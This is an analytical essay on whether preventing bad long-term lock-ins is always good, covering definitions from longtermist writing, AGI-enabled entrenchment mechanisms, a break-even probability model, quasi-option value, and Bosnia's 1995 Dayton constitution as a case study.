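# When a bad lock-in prevents a worse outcome, and what this means for preventing lock-in

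## What lock-in is and why preventing it is said to be safe

A lock-in is an event that largely settles how some feature of civilisation will turn out in the long run, such as who governs or which moral views guide those in power. Writers on the long-term future worry about lock-ins because new technology could let a regime or a moral code last for millions of years. The technology they mention most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. Many of them think preventing bad lock-ins is a safe aim, sensible even for someone with no idea whether the future will go well. The objection is that a bad lock-in can block something worse, in which case preventing it does harm.

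Both positions appear in an exchange on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. In 2023 Winston Oswald-Drummond posted *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, an essay on whether preventing human extinction is worthwhile. The essay used "existential risk" to cover both extinction and undesirable lock-ins that fall short of astronomical suffering. A commenter thought the two should not be grouped together. The commenter wrote that reducing extinction risk is bad if the future contains more bad than good, whereas making undesirable lock-ins less likely "seems robustly good" whether one expects the future to go well or badly. Oswald-Drummond accepted the objection to the grouping and promised to edit the post. He added, as a "minor point", that the claim about lock-ins was not strictly true, because a lock-in might be "not good" but still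 prevent a worse outcome. He gave no example and did not say how often such cases might arise.

The commenter identified a real asymmetry between preventing extinction and preventing lock-in. The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, each weighted by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives has an expected value of ten lives. Let V be the expected value of the future if humanity survives, and count extinction as zero. Lowering the probability of extinction by p is then worth p × V, which is a gain if V is positive and a loss if V is negative. Now take a lock-in worth L that would replace a future worth V. Lowering its probability by p is worth p × (V − L), which is a gain whenever V is greater than L, even if V is negative. For example, if the future is worth −10 without the lock-in and −50 with it, preventing the lock-in is still an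 improvement. Optimists and pessimists about the future can therefore both support this work. "Robustly good" means good in expectation under every reasonable view of how valuable the future will be.

Existential risks threaten to cause extinction or to permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a world dictatorship that nobody could ever end. An s-risk is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, such as factory farming spread across thousands of star systems. S-risks matter to the objection because they are the clearest candidates for outcomes worse than an ordinary bad lock-in.

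For some years extinction got most of the attention. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called Maxipok: anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out and disputes this rule. The rule makes sense if possible futures fall into two clusters, one very good and one very bad, an assumption that Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls Dichotomy. If many futures lie in between, locking civilisation into a mediocre world can be a huge loss even if nobody dies. Interest has moved accordingly. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* describes a shift over a decade towards dangers such as extreme concentration of power. It calls the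 change confusing, since it seems extremely hard for anything people do now to have a predictable effect on the world in trillions of years. Extinction plainly would have such an effect, but whether anything else could depends on what a lock-in is and how one could last.

### Lock-in and persistent path-dependence

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful definition of lock-in. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before that time and much less uncertain afterward, so that only a narrow set of possibilities keeps any real probability. The report gives special attention to "global value lock-in", in which powerful actors might at first adopt any of many different values, but later all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside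 it.

The definition concerns what an observer could predict, so a locked-in society can still keep changing, as the philosopher William MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He calls the definition the best he knows but finds the word "lock-in" awkward, because it suggests a state that society cannot leave. In some of the central cases, a ruling group could change course at any time but never does. Defining a locked-in state as one that very probably persists would depend heavily on what counts as persisting. A strict reading would exclude a society stuck forever in a cycle of boom and bust, as well as a turning point whose effects outlive the arrangements it creates. MacAskill's example of such a turning point is whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligent AI that does what its makers intend.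 The winner's form of government might change many times over the following centuries, but which country had won could still matter a great deal throughout the long run.

He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". An event is persistently path-dependent if history could easily have gone another way, if the effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and if those effects should change how valuable we expect the future to be. On this account, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence. There is no clear boundary between the two, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant".

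Neither concept implies that lock-in is bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that very stable institutions could be an existential risk if people built them around poorly chosen values, but that liberal democracy may need some kinds of stability to survive in the long run. Formation Research, a young non-profit that works on lock-in, defines it more simply as a feature of the world that stays stable for a long time, and sorts lock-ins into positive, neutral and negative. The shape of the pyramids at Giza, which has hardly changed in some 4,500 years, is neutral because nobody wants to make it more or less stable. Negative lock-ins are harmful, oppressive, persistent or widespread. Formation Research offers only a few tentative examples of positive lock-ins, such as a permanent rule against banning criticism, and each makes other lock-ins less likely. The list is short because people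 are poor judges of which of their own values deserve to last.

It is natural to call a lock-in bad if its result is worse than what civilisation could otherwise have achieved. Such a lock-in may still be better than what would actually have happened without it.

### How a regime or a set of values could last

History suggests that it is hard to lock in the future, since dynasties end and children reject what their parents believed. MacAskill argues in his Forethought essay that past upheaval is only weak evidence that upheaval will continue forever. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it still comes to rest in one slot. Rulers have lost control because they die, cannot choose their successors' values, and cannot build institutions that stay faithful to their wishes, and because inventions, natural disasters and foreign rivals upset their plans. He argues that technology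 could remove these causes of upheaval.

The mechanism that writers have described in most detail is an institution that AGI enforces. Suppose one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to make a constitution permanent. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the state, or builds every military and police robot to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in doubtful cases. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, in many places so that no local disaster can destroy them all. The working copies will keep learning and might drift from their purpose, so the institution periodically loads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. Two rival powers could bind themselves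 to a treaty in much the same way, provided each could verify what the other's machines were built to do.

The scheme's weak point is that an AI system's goals may drift as it learns new facts, even though digital error correction can keep its stored information intact for millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often to a tested state and settling hard questions by a majority vote among many copies with different experiences. A very cautious institution could even forbid any line of thought that might unsettle its values, though this would bring philosophy to a halt. They conclude that, given AGI, an institution backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue its aims for at least millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would want to do this, and they concede that nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the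 goals its makers intend.

Very long lives would be a simpler means of lock-in. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who, in the 1950s, could upload his mind or train a close imitation of it, and then fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine that stopped ageing would have a similar but milder effect, since the people in power when it arrived could stay there. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality is enough to keep values stable, and ordinary experience supports his doubt, because people change their minds within a single life. Stable values become more likely if people can also edit their own minds. A believer could then make his faith immune to evidence, and might come under social pressure to do so.

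Designing our successors would remove the differences in values between generations. Most minds created after AGI will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose their preferences. A dictator could create subjects who had no wish to rebel, and so would need no secret police. Moral progress could also end without a dictator. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them, and moral progress may work similarly. If so, well-meaning people who each design successors to share the morality of their time could end it unintentionally.

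Competition is another source of change, and global dominance would end it. A world government, or a single country with no serious rival, would not face the outside pressure that has forced earlier states to reform or collapse. Change could also stop while many powers remained, if defence became much easier than attack. Each power would then keep what it held, and the first division of resources would last. MacAskill thinks this could happen with the settlement of space, where whoever first claimed a star system, or bought it at auction, might hold it indefinitely. He admits that the historical evidence points the other way, since castles and trenches favoured the defender only until someone found a way to overcome them. His argument depends on the idea that invention will one day run out, after which no new weapon would appear to overcome the defences.

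Some of these mechanisms require more intention than others. An AGI-enforced constitution takes a deliberate effort by a dominant power, while the division of space could become permanent by default. A regime also wouldn't need to secure permanent rule at the start, since a few years of secure rule might give it the means to extend its hold, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover, though this is his personal judgement and isn't based on a model. Still, the case for taking lock-in seriously requires only a modest probability that one of the mechanisms works, because the consequences would be so large.

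### The case for prevention

People in the past were often confidently wrong about morality. If a slave-owning society had been able to make its values permanent, it would have made slavery permanent too, with the approval of many of its most respected citizens. The present generation probably has moral errors to correct as well. In the passages of *What We Owe the Future* that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill concludes that humanity should make as much moral progress as it can before any point of lock-in, and that it might be worth spending many centuries on this. He also wants to prevent smaller lock-ins along the way, because each one closes off options that people may later need.

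People in the future will know more about ethics, and they will also have seen how the first AGI systems behave and which institutions coped with them. Economists use the term "option value" for the advantage of leaving a choice to people who will be better informed. According to *Option value*, an entry on the EA Forum, this advantage arises when costs and benefits are uncertain, information improves with time and the decision can be delayed. Environmental economists use the idea to value postponing irreversible decisions. A government unsure whether to flood a valley for a reservoir keeps both options by waiting, because it can still flood the valley in ten years but could not restore it after flooding.

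Lock-in has the same lopsided structure. A feature of the future that is still unsettled can be locked in later, but locking it in cannot be undone. So someone who is unsure whether a proposed lock-in is good seems to lose little by waiting. *Adding important nuances to “preserve option value” arguments* describes the general argument that, because an irreversible action will still be available later, one should hold off even if it would be worth taking were this the only chance. The author uses such arguments himself and thinks they often get at something important but need more care than they usually receive.

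A typical citizen is unlikely to be the one who brings about an early lock-in. MacAskill argues in a Forethought essay that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic, and that a ruler who never has to answer an opposing argument has little reason to reflect on his values. If the lock-ins that are possible in the near future would come disproportionately from such people, a general policy of resisting lock-in looks sensible even without a detailed forecast.

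This case is strong and probably right for most purposes, but it rests on a weak premise, that the future will stay open until someone wise decides to close it. Another commenter under Oswald-Drummond's post remarked that option value also brings "option disvalue", since a civilisation that keeps its options open could still lose control and end in the worst case. MacAskill writes that declining to lock in one's values might seem reckless to a person in power if fascists then take over and lock in theirs. The reservoir example has no counterpart to this risk, because nobody else is waiting to do something worse to the valley.

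The word "undesirable" in the original comment is ambiguous. If it means "worse than what would otherwise have happened", then V − L is positive by definition and preventing undesirable lock-ins is always good in expectation, but nobody can tell which lock-ins are undesirable without first forecasting the alternative. If it means "worse than what civilisation could have achieved", undesirable lock-ins are much easier to recognise, but preventing them is not always good in expectation. A harsh but survivable world order falls short of what humanity could achieve, but may still be better than the war or tyranny that would otherwise have followed. Whether to prevent it depends on how likely that worse outcome is and how much worse it would be. In any particular case, there is a break-even probability of the worse outcome above which the bad lock-in is better in expectation.

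## How to test whether a bad lock-in is worth having

A lock-in can look bad compared to the best future civilisation could have reached, to no future at all, or to the future that would have happened without it. The same lock-in can be worse than one of these and better than another.

The best attainable future is the most demanding benchmark. Bostrom defines an existential risk partly as a threat to humanity's "potential for desirable future development", and Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) that this compares the world with the most optimistic future it could reach. Merely failing to get something wonderful then counts as a catastrophe. By this standard, a peaceful, comfortable world government that ended all moral progress would be a bad lock-in. Nearly every other lock-in would be bad too, since few would happen to preserve the best possible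 arrangements.

Being better than extinction is a much lower bar. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) defines the value of humanity's future as the value that an immediate and painless extinction would destroy. A lock-in is worse than extinction if the future it leads to has negative value, as a world of permanent slave labour might. People who agree on the facts can still disagree about which futures have negative value, because some give far more weight to suffering than to happiness.

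Some philosophers define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone overall exactly when that person would have been better off without it. The account gives odd results when one wrongdoer acts just before another. If a thief takes a man's wallet a moment before a second thief would have taken it, the first theft leaves the man no worse off, so the account implies that it did him no overall harm. A tyrant who seized the world an hour before a crueller rival would have could offer the same defence. He would still deserve condemnation, but someone deciding whether to stop him would need to know about the rival.

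A lock-in that is worse than what would happen without it is by definition worth preventing, but one that is only worse than the best attainable future, or worse than nothing, may not be. Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100 and a stagnant dictatorship is worth 20. Preventing the dictatorship does harm if it leads to a war that leaves a world worth 5. Even a lock-in worth −50, which is worse than nothing, may prevent an outcome worth −500.

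Nobody can be certain of such comparisons in advance. Greaves points out that a totalitarian takeover might look permanent to everyone living under it and still turn out to be brief. Cotton-Barratt and Ord deal with this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. In one of their examples, a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escape. Most of the expected value is lost when the regime takes power, and most of the remainder is lost if humanity later loses that chance. A test for whether to prevent a lock-in also has to use expected values.

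### The break-even probability

Suppose someone is able to prevent a lock-in whose expected value is v. If they prevent it, the future stays open. With probability q the worse outcome then follows, and it is worth w. Otherwise the future is worth g, which is an average over everything else that an open future might bring, including mediocre results and later lock-ins. Prevention therefore has an expected value of (1 − q) × g + q × w, and it is the better choice when this is greater than v. Provided that g is greater than v and v is greater than w, rearranging gives:

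q < (g − v) / (g − w)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. Its numerator is the gain from preventing the lock-in if the good result follows, and its denominator is the difference in value between the good result and the worst one.

Suppose g is 100 and v is 20. These values are invented, and nobody has measured a real lock-in this way. If the worse outcome is worth 0, the break-even probability is 80/100, or 80%, so preventing the lock-in is right unless the worse outcome is very likely. If the worse outcome is worth −500, the break-even probability falls to 80/600, or about 13%, so even a modest risk of it makes the lock-in the better choice.

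| Value of the worse outcome (w) | Break-even probability when g = 100 and v = 20 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 89% |
| 0 | 80% |
| −100 | 40% |
| −500 | 13% |
| −1,000 | 7% |
| −10,000 | 0.8% |

S-risks matter in the bottom row. If someone thinks that suffering on an astronomical scale would be a hundred times as bad as a flourishing future would be good, they should accept this lock-in once the chance of such suffering reaches 1%. Someone who gives the two equal weight should reject it until the chance reaches 40%. They disagree about ethics, so evidence about politics or technology would not settle the disagreement.

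Near the threshold, a small difference in w can change which option is better. Let q be 50%. If w is −50, the open future is worth 25 and prevention is better than a lock-in worth 20. If w is −70, the open future is worth 15 and the lock-in is better. In either case, choosing the wrong option loses only 5. Mistakes about q can matter much more when the worse outcome is extreme. With w at −500, each extra percentage point on q lowers the value of the open future by 6, so a rise from 10% to 20% lowers it from 40 to −20.

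Adding the same amount to g, v and w leaves the break-even probability unchanged, because the formula contains only differences. The test therefore doesn't depend on whether the lock-in is better or worse than nothing. If g is 100 and w is −500, a lock-in worth −50 has a break-even probability of 25%. Above that probability, the lock-in is the better choice even if everyone would prefer an empty world, because an empty world isn't one of the two options.

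Expected value may also be the wrong thing to compare. It treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as being as bad as a certain loss of 10, but many people would much prefer the certain loss. *Should longtermists recommend hastening* argues that even people who care greatly about the far future should use a decision theory that gives more weight to the worst cases. One simple version squares the probability of the better result and uses that as its weight. In the example, this lowers the break-even probability from 80% to about 55% when w is 0, and from 13% to about 7% when w is −500. Cautious people should therefore be more willing to accept a bad lock-in, if the lock-in really is the safe option. The paper also finds that theories like this sometimes recommend hastening human extinction, which many readers will take as a reason to reject the ethical views behind that recommendation. Expected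 value remains a reasonable starting point, but someone averse to risk should treat its thresholds as upper limits.

### What has to be true of the lock-in

The formula alone makes bad lock-ins too easy to justify, because it assumes there are only two options and that the lock-in does exactly what its defenders claim. Would-be dictators commonly say the alternative is chaos. Such an argument should persuade people only if four conditions hold. The figures below all come from one case, in which g is 100, v is 20, w is −500 and q is 20%, so the open future is worth −20 and the lock-in starts out ahead by 40.

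A bad lock-in is worth having only if the probability of the worse outcome, multiplied by how bad it would be, is large enough. An alternative only slightly worse than the lock-in doesn't justify much even if it is very probable. With w at 10, its probability would have to exceed 89%. A terrible alternative doesn't justify much either if its probability is tiny. Defenders of a lock-in often describe the worse outcome in detail but leave its probability vague.

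The lock-in must also block the worse outcome. A world government might prevent war between states and still collapse into civil war, or build the technology it was supposed to keep out of use. Let r be the chance that the worse outcome arrives despite the lock-in. The lock-in is then worth (1 − r) × v + r × w. If r is 5%, this comes to −6, which is still better than the −20 from preventing the lock-in. If r is 10%, the lock-in halves the 20% danger, but its value falls to −32, so in this example it isn't worth the permanent loss of a good future.

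A third requirement is that nothing less permanent would do as well. Suppose a temporary arrangement lowers the value of every outcome by 5 and cuts the chance of the worse outcome from 20% to 10%. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 − 5 = 35. This is higher than the lock-in's 20, even though the lock-in removes the danger entirely and the arrangement only halves it. The arrangement does better because it keeps the good future available whenever the worse outcome doesn't happen.

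Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes some ways to make agreements less permanent when people might make them before knowing how advanced AI will change the world. The parties could give a deal an expiry date, or settle only the next twenty years and promise to negotiate again. They could limit the share of future resources that anyone may sign away. They could also agree to void the deal if a later and wiser judge finds that it was ill-conceived from the start. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after thirty years, partly because its signatories did not know what the continent's resources would be worth.

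Temporary arrangements have their own weaknesses. If one party has grown much stronger by the time a deal expires, the new terms will favour it, and the weaker party will lose much of the protection it bargained for. Both sides can foresee this, so they may race for a stronger position as the date approaches, and the original deal may fall apart early. Whether this happens depends on how fast the balance of power is shifting. This is a reason to examine each temporary measure closely, but temporary measures may still work.

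Finally, the lock-in must not raise the chance of something worse still. Machinery that keeps one regime in power forever would be a great prize for anyone who seized it. Suppose that creating the lock-in adds a 1% chance of an outcome worth −5,000, which could not otherwise occur. That lowers the lock-in's value from 20 to about −30, below the −20 of the open future. This condition is the easiest to overlook, because people who propose a lock-in usually have one danger in mind and imagine its founders staying in control.

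These conditions apply to one lock-in at a time. An action that makes many lock-ins less likely at once needs a wider calculation, as does any case where nobody can estimate q and w even roughly.

### What waiting is worth

People can often postpone a decision about a lock-in while they learn more, but the test so far assumes they must choose now or never. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, showed how to value the option to wait. Henry's example was a proposed ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He found that a planner who replaces each uncertain benefit with its average will take irreversible steps too often, even if the planner is not averse to risk.

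Environmental economists call the value of learning before an irreversible choice "quasi-option value", to distinguish it from an older notion of option value that depends on risk aversion. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest that its owner can keep or turn into farmland. The benefits of farming are certain, but the value of the forest will become clear only in the second of two periods.

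Suppose keeping the forest for good is equally likely to prove worth 300 or 60. Clearing it now is worth 190. Clearing it in the second period is worth 140, because the owner misses the early harvests. An owner who has to decide once and for all will clear the forest now, because keeping it is worth only 180 on average. An owner who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise. Waiting is therefore worth 220, the average of 300 and 140, which is 30 more than clearing now is worth. Learning raises the value of leaving the forest alone for now from 180 to 220, and this increase of 40 is the quasi-option value.

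This value can never be negative, because an owner who learns something can always ignore it and do what he would have done anyway. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, proves this from the fact that choosing the best option in each case and then averaging the results gives at least as much as choosing the option with the best average.

But *Option value* makes clear that a positive quasi-option value does not mean that waiting is right. If clearing the forest now were worth 230, learning would still add 40 to the value of leaving it standing, but clearing now would be worth 10 more than waiting. For business investment in general, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) concludes that a firm should commit to a project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information the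 firm would gain by waiting.

*Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) reports that Arrow and Fisher accepted that their idea could apply outside environmental economics, since uncertainty and irreversibility occur in many kinds of decision. Two of their assumptions are less secure when the decision concerns the future of civilisation. The first is that the owner will learn about the forest whatever he does with it, which Hanemann (1985) calls "independent learning" in *Quasi-Option Value*. People might learn very little about a new form of government until they try it, and waiting has no quasi-option value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. The second assumption is that the forest will still be standing when the wait is over.

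The earlier example of a lock-in worth 20 shows how much that matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the world is dangerous, in which case an open future ends in the outcome worth −500 unless a lock-in blocks it. Otherwise the world is safe, and an open future is worth 100. If people must choose now or never, the lock-in is better, because it is worth 20 and an open future has an expected value of −20, as before. But if people will find out whether the world is dangerous before anything goes wrong, they can wait and use the lock-in only if it is. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. So a lock-in can pass the break-even test comfortably and still be a serious mistake, because the test leaves out the option of deciding later.

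The worse outcome could arrive during the wait, with probability h if the world is dangerous. If it does, people get −500 instead of 20, a loss of 520. Since there is only a one-in-five chance that the world is dangerous, the value of waiting falls to 84 − 104 × h. This is less than the 20 from an immediate lock-in when h is more than about 62%.

That threshold favours waiting, because it assumes that the wait teaches people everything they need to know. Suppose instead that the wait reveals the answer only with probability a, and that people who learn nothing go ahead with the lock-in afterwards. Waiting is then worth 20 + 64 × a − 104 × h, where 64 × a is the gain from learning and 104 × h is the loss from danger. Waiting is better than locking in at once only if h is below about 0.62 × a. If people have a 50% chance of learning the answer, they should lock in at once if h is above 31%.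 If the chance is 25%, the limit is 15%. If they will learn nothing, even a slight danger makes waiting worse than locking in at once.

Climate policy involves the same trade-off. The OECD chapter notes that postponing action on global warming avoids sinking money into controls that may prove unnecessary, but warming and its damage can increase, so both acting and waiting are partly irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a simple model in which waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points may come soon. The same work reports that studies with realistic figures usually favour early action, such as a carbon tax. Climate scientists have at least some data for estimating the speeds of learning and climate change, but for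 most lock-ins both a and h are guesses.

Unlike civilisation, the forest also has a single owner, who chooses in both periods and wants the same things throughout. A commenter under *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* said that the case for keeping options open is strongest when they are one's own, and that humanity as a whole may choose quite differently from the person who did the waiting. This is a particular problem for those who use option value to argue for human survival. In the example, it means that *a* has to be the chance that people learn the answer and then act on it, which may be much lower than the chance that somebody learns it.

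A lock-in may also stop being possible during the wait. Forethought points out that some agreements are possible only while the parties are uncertain. Two rivals might agree to share power while neither knows who would win a contest, but once the winner is obvious, he has little reason to sign. This lowers the value of waiting in the same way as an early disaster, because a dangerous world that needed the lock-in doesn't get it. If the wait is certain to reveal the answer, but there is a 30% chance that the lock-in will no longer be possible by then, waiting is worth about 53, down from 84 but still well above the 20 from locking in at once.

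## Bosnia's 1995 peace settlement

The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina ended in December 1995 with a constitution that bars Jews, Roma and many other citizens from the country's highest offices. The mediators knew that this probably violated human rights, but they accepted it to secure peace. The case is useful because the danger was a real war and enough time has passed to see what happened to the emergency rules.

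Most Bosnians were Bosniaks (who are mostly Muslim), Serbs or Croats. Bosnia declared independence from Yugoslavia in March 1992, after a referendum that ethnic Serbs boycotted. Bosnian Serb forces, with support from Serbia and Montenegro, then took up arms to partition the country. Bosniaks and Croats also fought each other until March 1994, when they agreed to form a federation. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed up to 8,000 Bosniak men and boys from Srebrenica, in what the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum calls the largest massacre in Europe since the Holocaust.

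The best estimate of the war's death toll is 104,732, from Zwierzchowski and Tabeau (2010), *Rat u Bosni i Hercegovini 1992.-1995*. They combined twelve lists of the dead and missing, including army records, death registers and exhumation records. They checked the names against the 1991 census and removed duplicates and people who later appeared on voter rolls, which left 89,186 recorded deaths. They then used the overlap between the lists to estimate how many deaths were missing from all of them. If two independent lists share most of their names, few victims are likely to be missing from both. This added 15,546 deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 14,092 to 17,494.

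The method is sensitive to spelling mistakes, which make one victim look like two and so shrink the overlap. Without a correction for these errors, the total would have been 167,426, which the two demographers thought far too high. The United Nations tribunal for crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia adopted 104,732 as its final figure (ICTY 2011). A separate count by a research centre in Sarajevo came to 97,207, about half the widely believed figure of 200,000, according to the Institute for War and Peace Reporting's *Bosnia's Book of the Dead*.

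### The constitution in Annex 4

The peace treaty is called the Dayton Agreement, after the Ohio city near which the parties negotiated it. Its fourth annex is the country's constitution. The text is in *Constitution of Bosnia and Herzegovina*, published by the Office of the High Representative, the international official who oversees the peace. The constitution divides the country into two "entities": the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina, which the Bosniaks and Croats had formed, and Republika Srpska, where Serbs predominate. It names Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and groups everyone else as "Others".

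Three people share the presidency. Voters in the Federation elect a Bosniak and a Croat, while voters in Republika Srpska elect a Serb. Jews cannot hold any of the seats, nor can Serbs who live in the Federation or Bosniaks who live in Republika Srpska. Two members can outvote the third, but the third has three days to declare that the decision would destroy a vital interest of his entity. The decision fails if two-thirds of the legislators who represent his side confirm his declaration within ten days.

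Parliament has two chambers, and every law must pass both. The House of Peoples consists of five Bosniaks, five Croats and five Serbs. Any three of the five delegates from one people can declare that a proposal threatens their people's vital interests, a term the constitution leaves undefined. The proposal then needs a majority of each people's delegates. Two-thirds of the members from either entity can also block any measure by opposing it. Republika Srpska elects 14 of the 42 members of the House of Representatives, so ten of them can stop a bill that the other 32 support.

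Amending the constitution takes a decision of parliament, with a two-thirds majority of those voting in the House of Representatives. The vetoes apply to that decision too, so each people can block the removal of its own veto.

The High Representative cannot break the deadlock either. High Representatives have imposed ordinary laws and rewritten the constitutions of the two entities, but they have treated the state constitution as outside their powers. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009) recounts how Carl Bildt, the High Representative in 1996, proposed to use his powers to correct a wrong cross-reference in the text. The American Secretary of State thought his powers did not allow this, and Bildt eventually just published a corrected version. Parliament first amended the constitution in March 2009, to settle the status of a single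 district.

### What the settlement has cost

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, complained that they could not stand for the presidency or the House of Peoples because of their origin. Both had held prominent public positions, and Finci was Bosnia's ambassador to Switzerland when the court heard their case. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative's *Sejdic and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina*, the rules that barred them also exclude members of 14 national minorities and anyone who declines to declare an ethnic affiliation.

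The court found unlawful discrimination, by 14 votes to 3 for the House of Peoples and by 16 to 1 for the presidency. It accepted that the rules were originally meant to restore peace, but held that keeping them was no longer proportionate. The former enemies had merged their forces into one small professional army, and Bosnia had twice promised European institutions that it would change its election law. The judges also thought other forms of power-sharing could protect the three peoples without excluding everyone else. They did not decide whether Bosnia was to blame for adopting the rules in 1995, but held it responsible for maintaining them.

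The vetoes weaken government for all citizens. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, concluded in 2005 that the combined safeguards made effective government "extremely difficult, if not impossible". The system had more or less worked only because the High Representative could step in. Politicians seldom used the vital interest veto, but the number of vetoes understates the harm because, in the commission's view, nobody puts a measure to the vote when they expect a veto.

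Bosnia's politicians have never carried out the judgment. Every attempt at reform between 2006 and 2014 failed, even though for five of those years the European Union refused to bring its association agreement with Bosnia into force without constitutional reform. Reform is difficult partly because every alternative redistributes power among the three peoples. One proposal in 2006 would have kept two presidency seats for the Federation but dropped the ethnic labels. The Venice Commission pointed out that two Bosniaks might then win both, leaving the Croats with none. A rule against this would sometimes have to give a seat to a candidate with fewer votes. The European Implementation Network's *Racial discrimination in the democratic system* records that a campaigner from a minority rights organisation was still giving briefings on the case in 2023. The High Representative's office has been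 reduced to appeals such as *Authorities must end shameful and severe violation of the principle of equality*.

Later applicants also won in Strasbourg, but the constitution did not change. Azra Zornić, who would not declare an affiliation with any of the three peoples, won in 2014, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniak from Republika Srpska, won in 2016. Slaven Kovačević then argued that the rules wronged him as a voter because he could not vote for the candidates he preferred. A chamber of the court agreed in 2023, but the Grand Chamber ruled his application inadmissible in June 2025.

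The settlement came under more direct attack in 2025. In February a Bosnian court convicted Milorad Dodik, the president of Republika Srpska, of defying the High Representative's decisions. The entity's assembly responded with laws to keep the state's police and courts off its territory, but the Constitutional Court blocked them. Dodik lost his appeal and his office in August. The crisis ended without a war, but one of the two entities still contested the state's authority thirty years after Dayton.

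### Whether peace depended on it

Judge Giovanni Bonello, who dissented in *Sejdić and Finci*, believed that only this delicate balance of ethnic shares had ended the war. He accused the majority of risking the peace for two men's right to stand for election. If he was right that the war would otherwise have continued, the exclusion is easy to defend, because the war killed about 2,300 people a month on average.

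However, the fighting had already paused when the parties adopted the constitution. The court described a "very fragile ceasefire", so the danger was that the war would resume, and nobody knows how likely that was. The ethnic restrictions were also added after the parties had agreed on a set of principles in September 1995, and the mediators reportedly accepted them only because some of the parties demanded them strongly. Those demands don't show that the parties would have gone back to war over the restrictions.

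Bonello also treated the settlement as a single package, although it had two separable parts. One part guaranteed each of the three peoples a share of power, and it is hard to imagine their leaders signing without some such guarantee. The other part excluded everyone else. The Roma and Jewish communities had no seat at the talks and no army, so the negotiators risked little by leaving them out. The House of Peoples could have included a few seats for Others without taking a veto away from anyone. Opening the presidency to Others was harder, because it had only three seats, and an Other could win one only if one of the three peoples lost theirs. A fourth seat might have solved this, though it would have made an already awkward institution more so.

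No one can observe how a country would have fared under a different constitution, so political scientists have compared many settlements. In 2003 Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie examined 38 civil wars that ended in negotiated settlements between 1945 and 1998. They modelled how long the peace lasted and found that it was more likely to endure when a settlement shared more kinds of power (political, territorial, military or economic). Philip Roeder and Donald Rothchild, however, argued in 2005 that power-sharing can help to end a war but tends to undermine peace and democracy later, because it gives ethnic leaders a secure position from which to make new demands and the means to paralyse government when they don't get their way. They preferred to limit what the central government could decide and to divide its powers among several bodies with different majorities.

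Bosnia fits parts of both accounts, since it has gone thirty years without war but its politics have been obstructive throughout. The statistical evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody assigns settlements to wars at random. Suppose that, whatever the two sides sign, peace lasts 80% of the time in 40 wars where they are exhausted and 40% of the time in another 40 where they are still eager to fight. If 30 of the exhausted pairs but only 10 of the eager ones choose power-sharing, peace will last in 70% of the cases with power-sharing and 50% of those without. Power-sharing would then appear to raise the chance of peace by 20 percentage points even though it had no effect.

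The bias can also run the other way, because the most distrustful enemies may insist on the most guarantees, which would make power-sharing look worse than it is. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the length of a war, but exhaustion and mistrust are hard to measure. They also can't learn much from a sample of only negotiated settlements about whether a settlement is better than fighting until one side wins.

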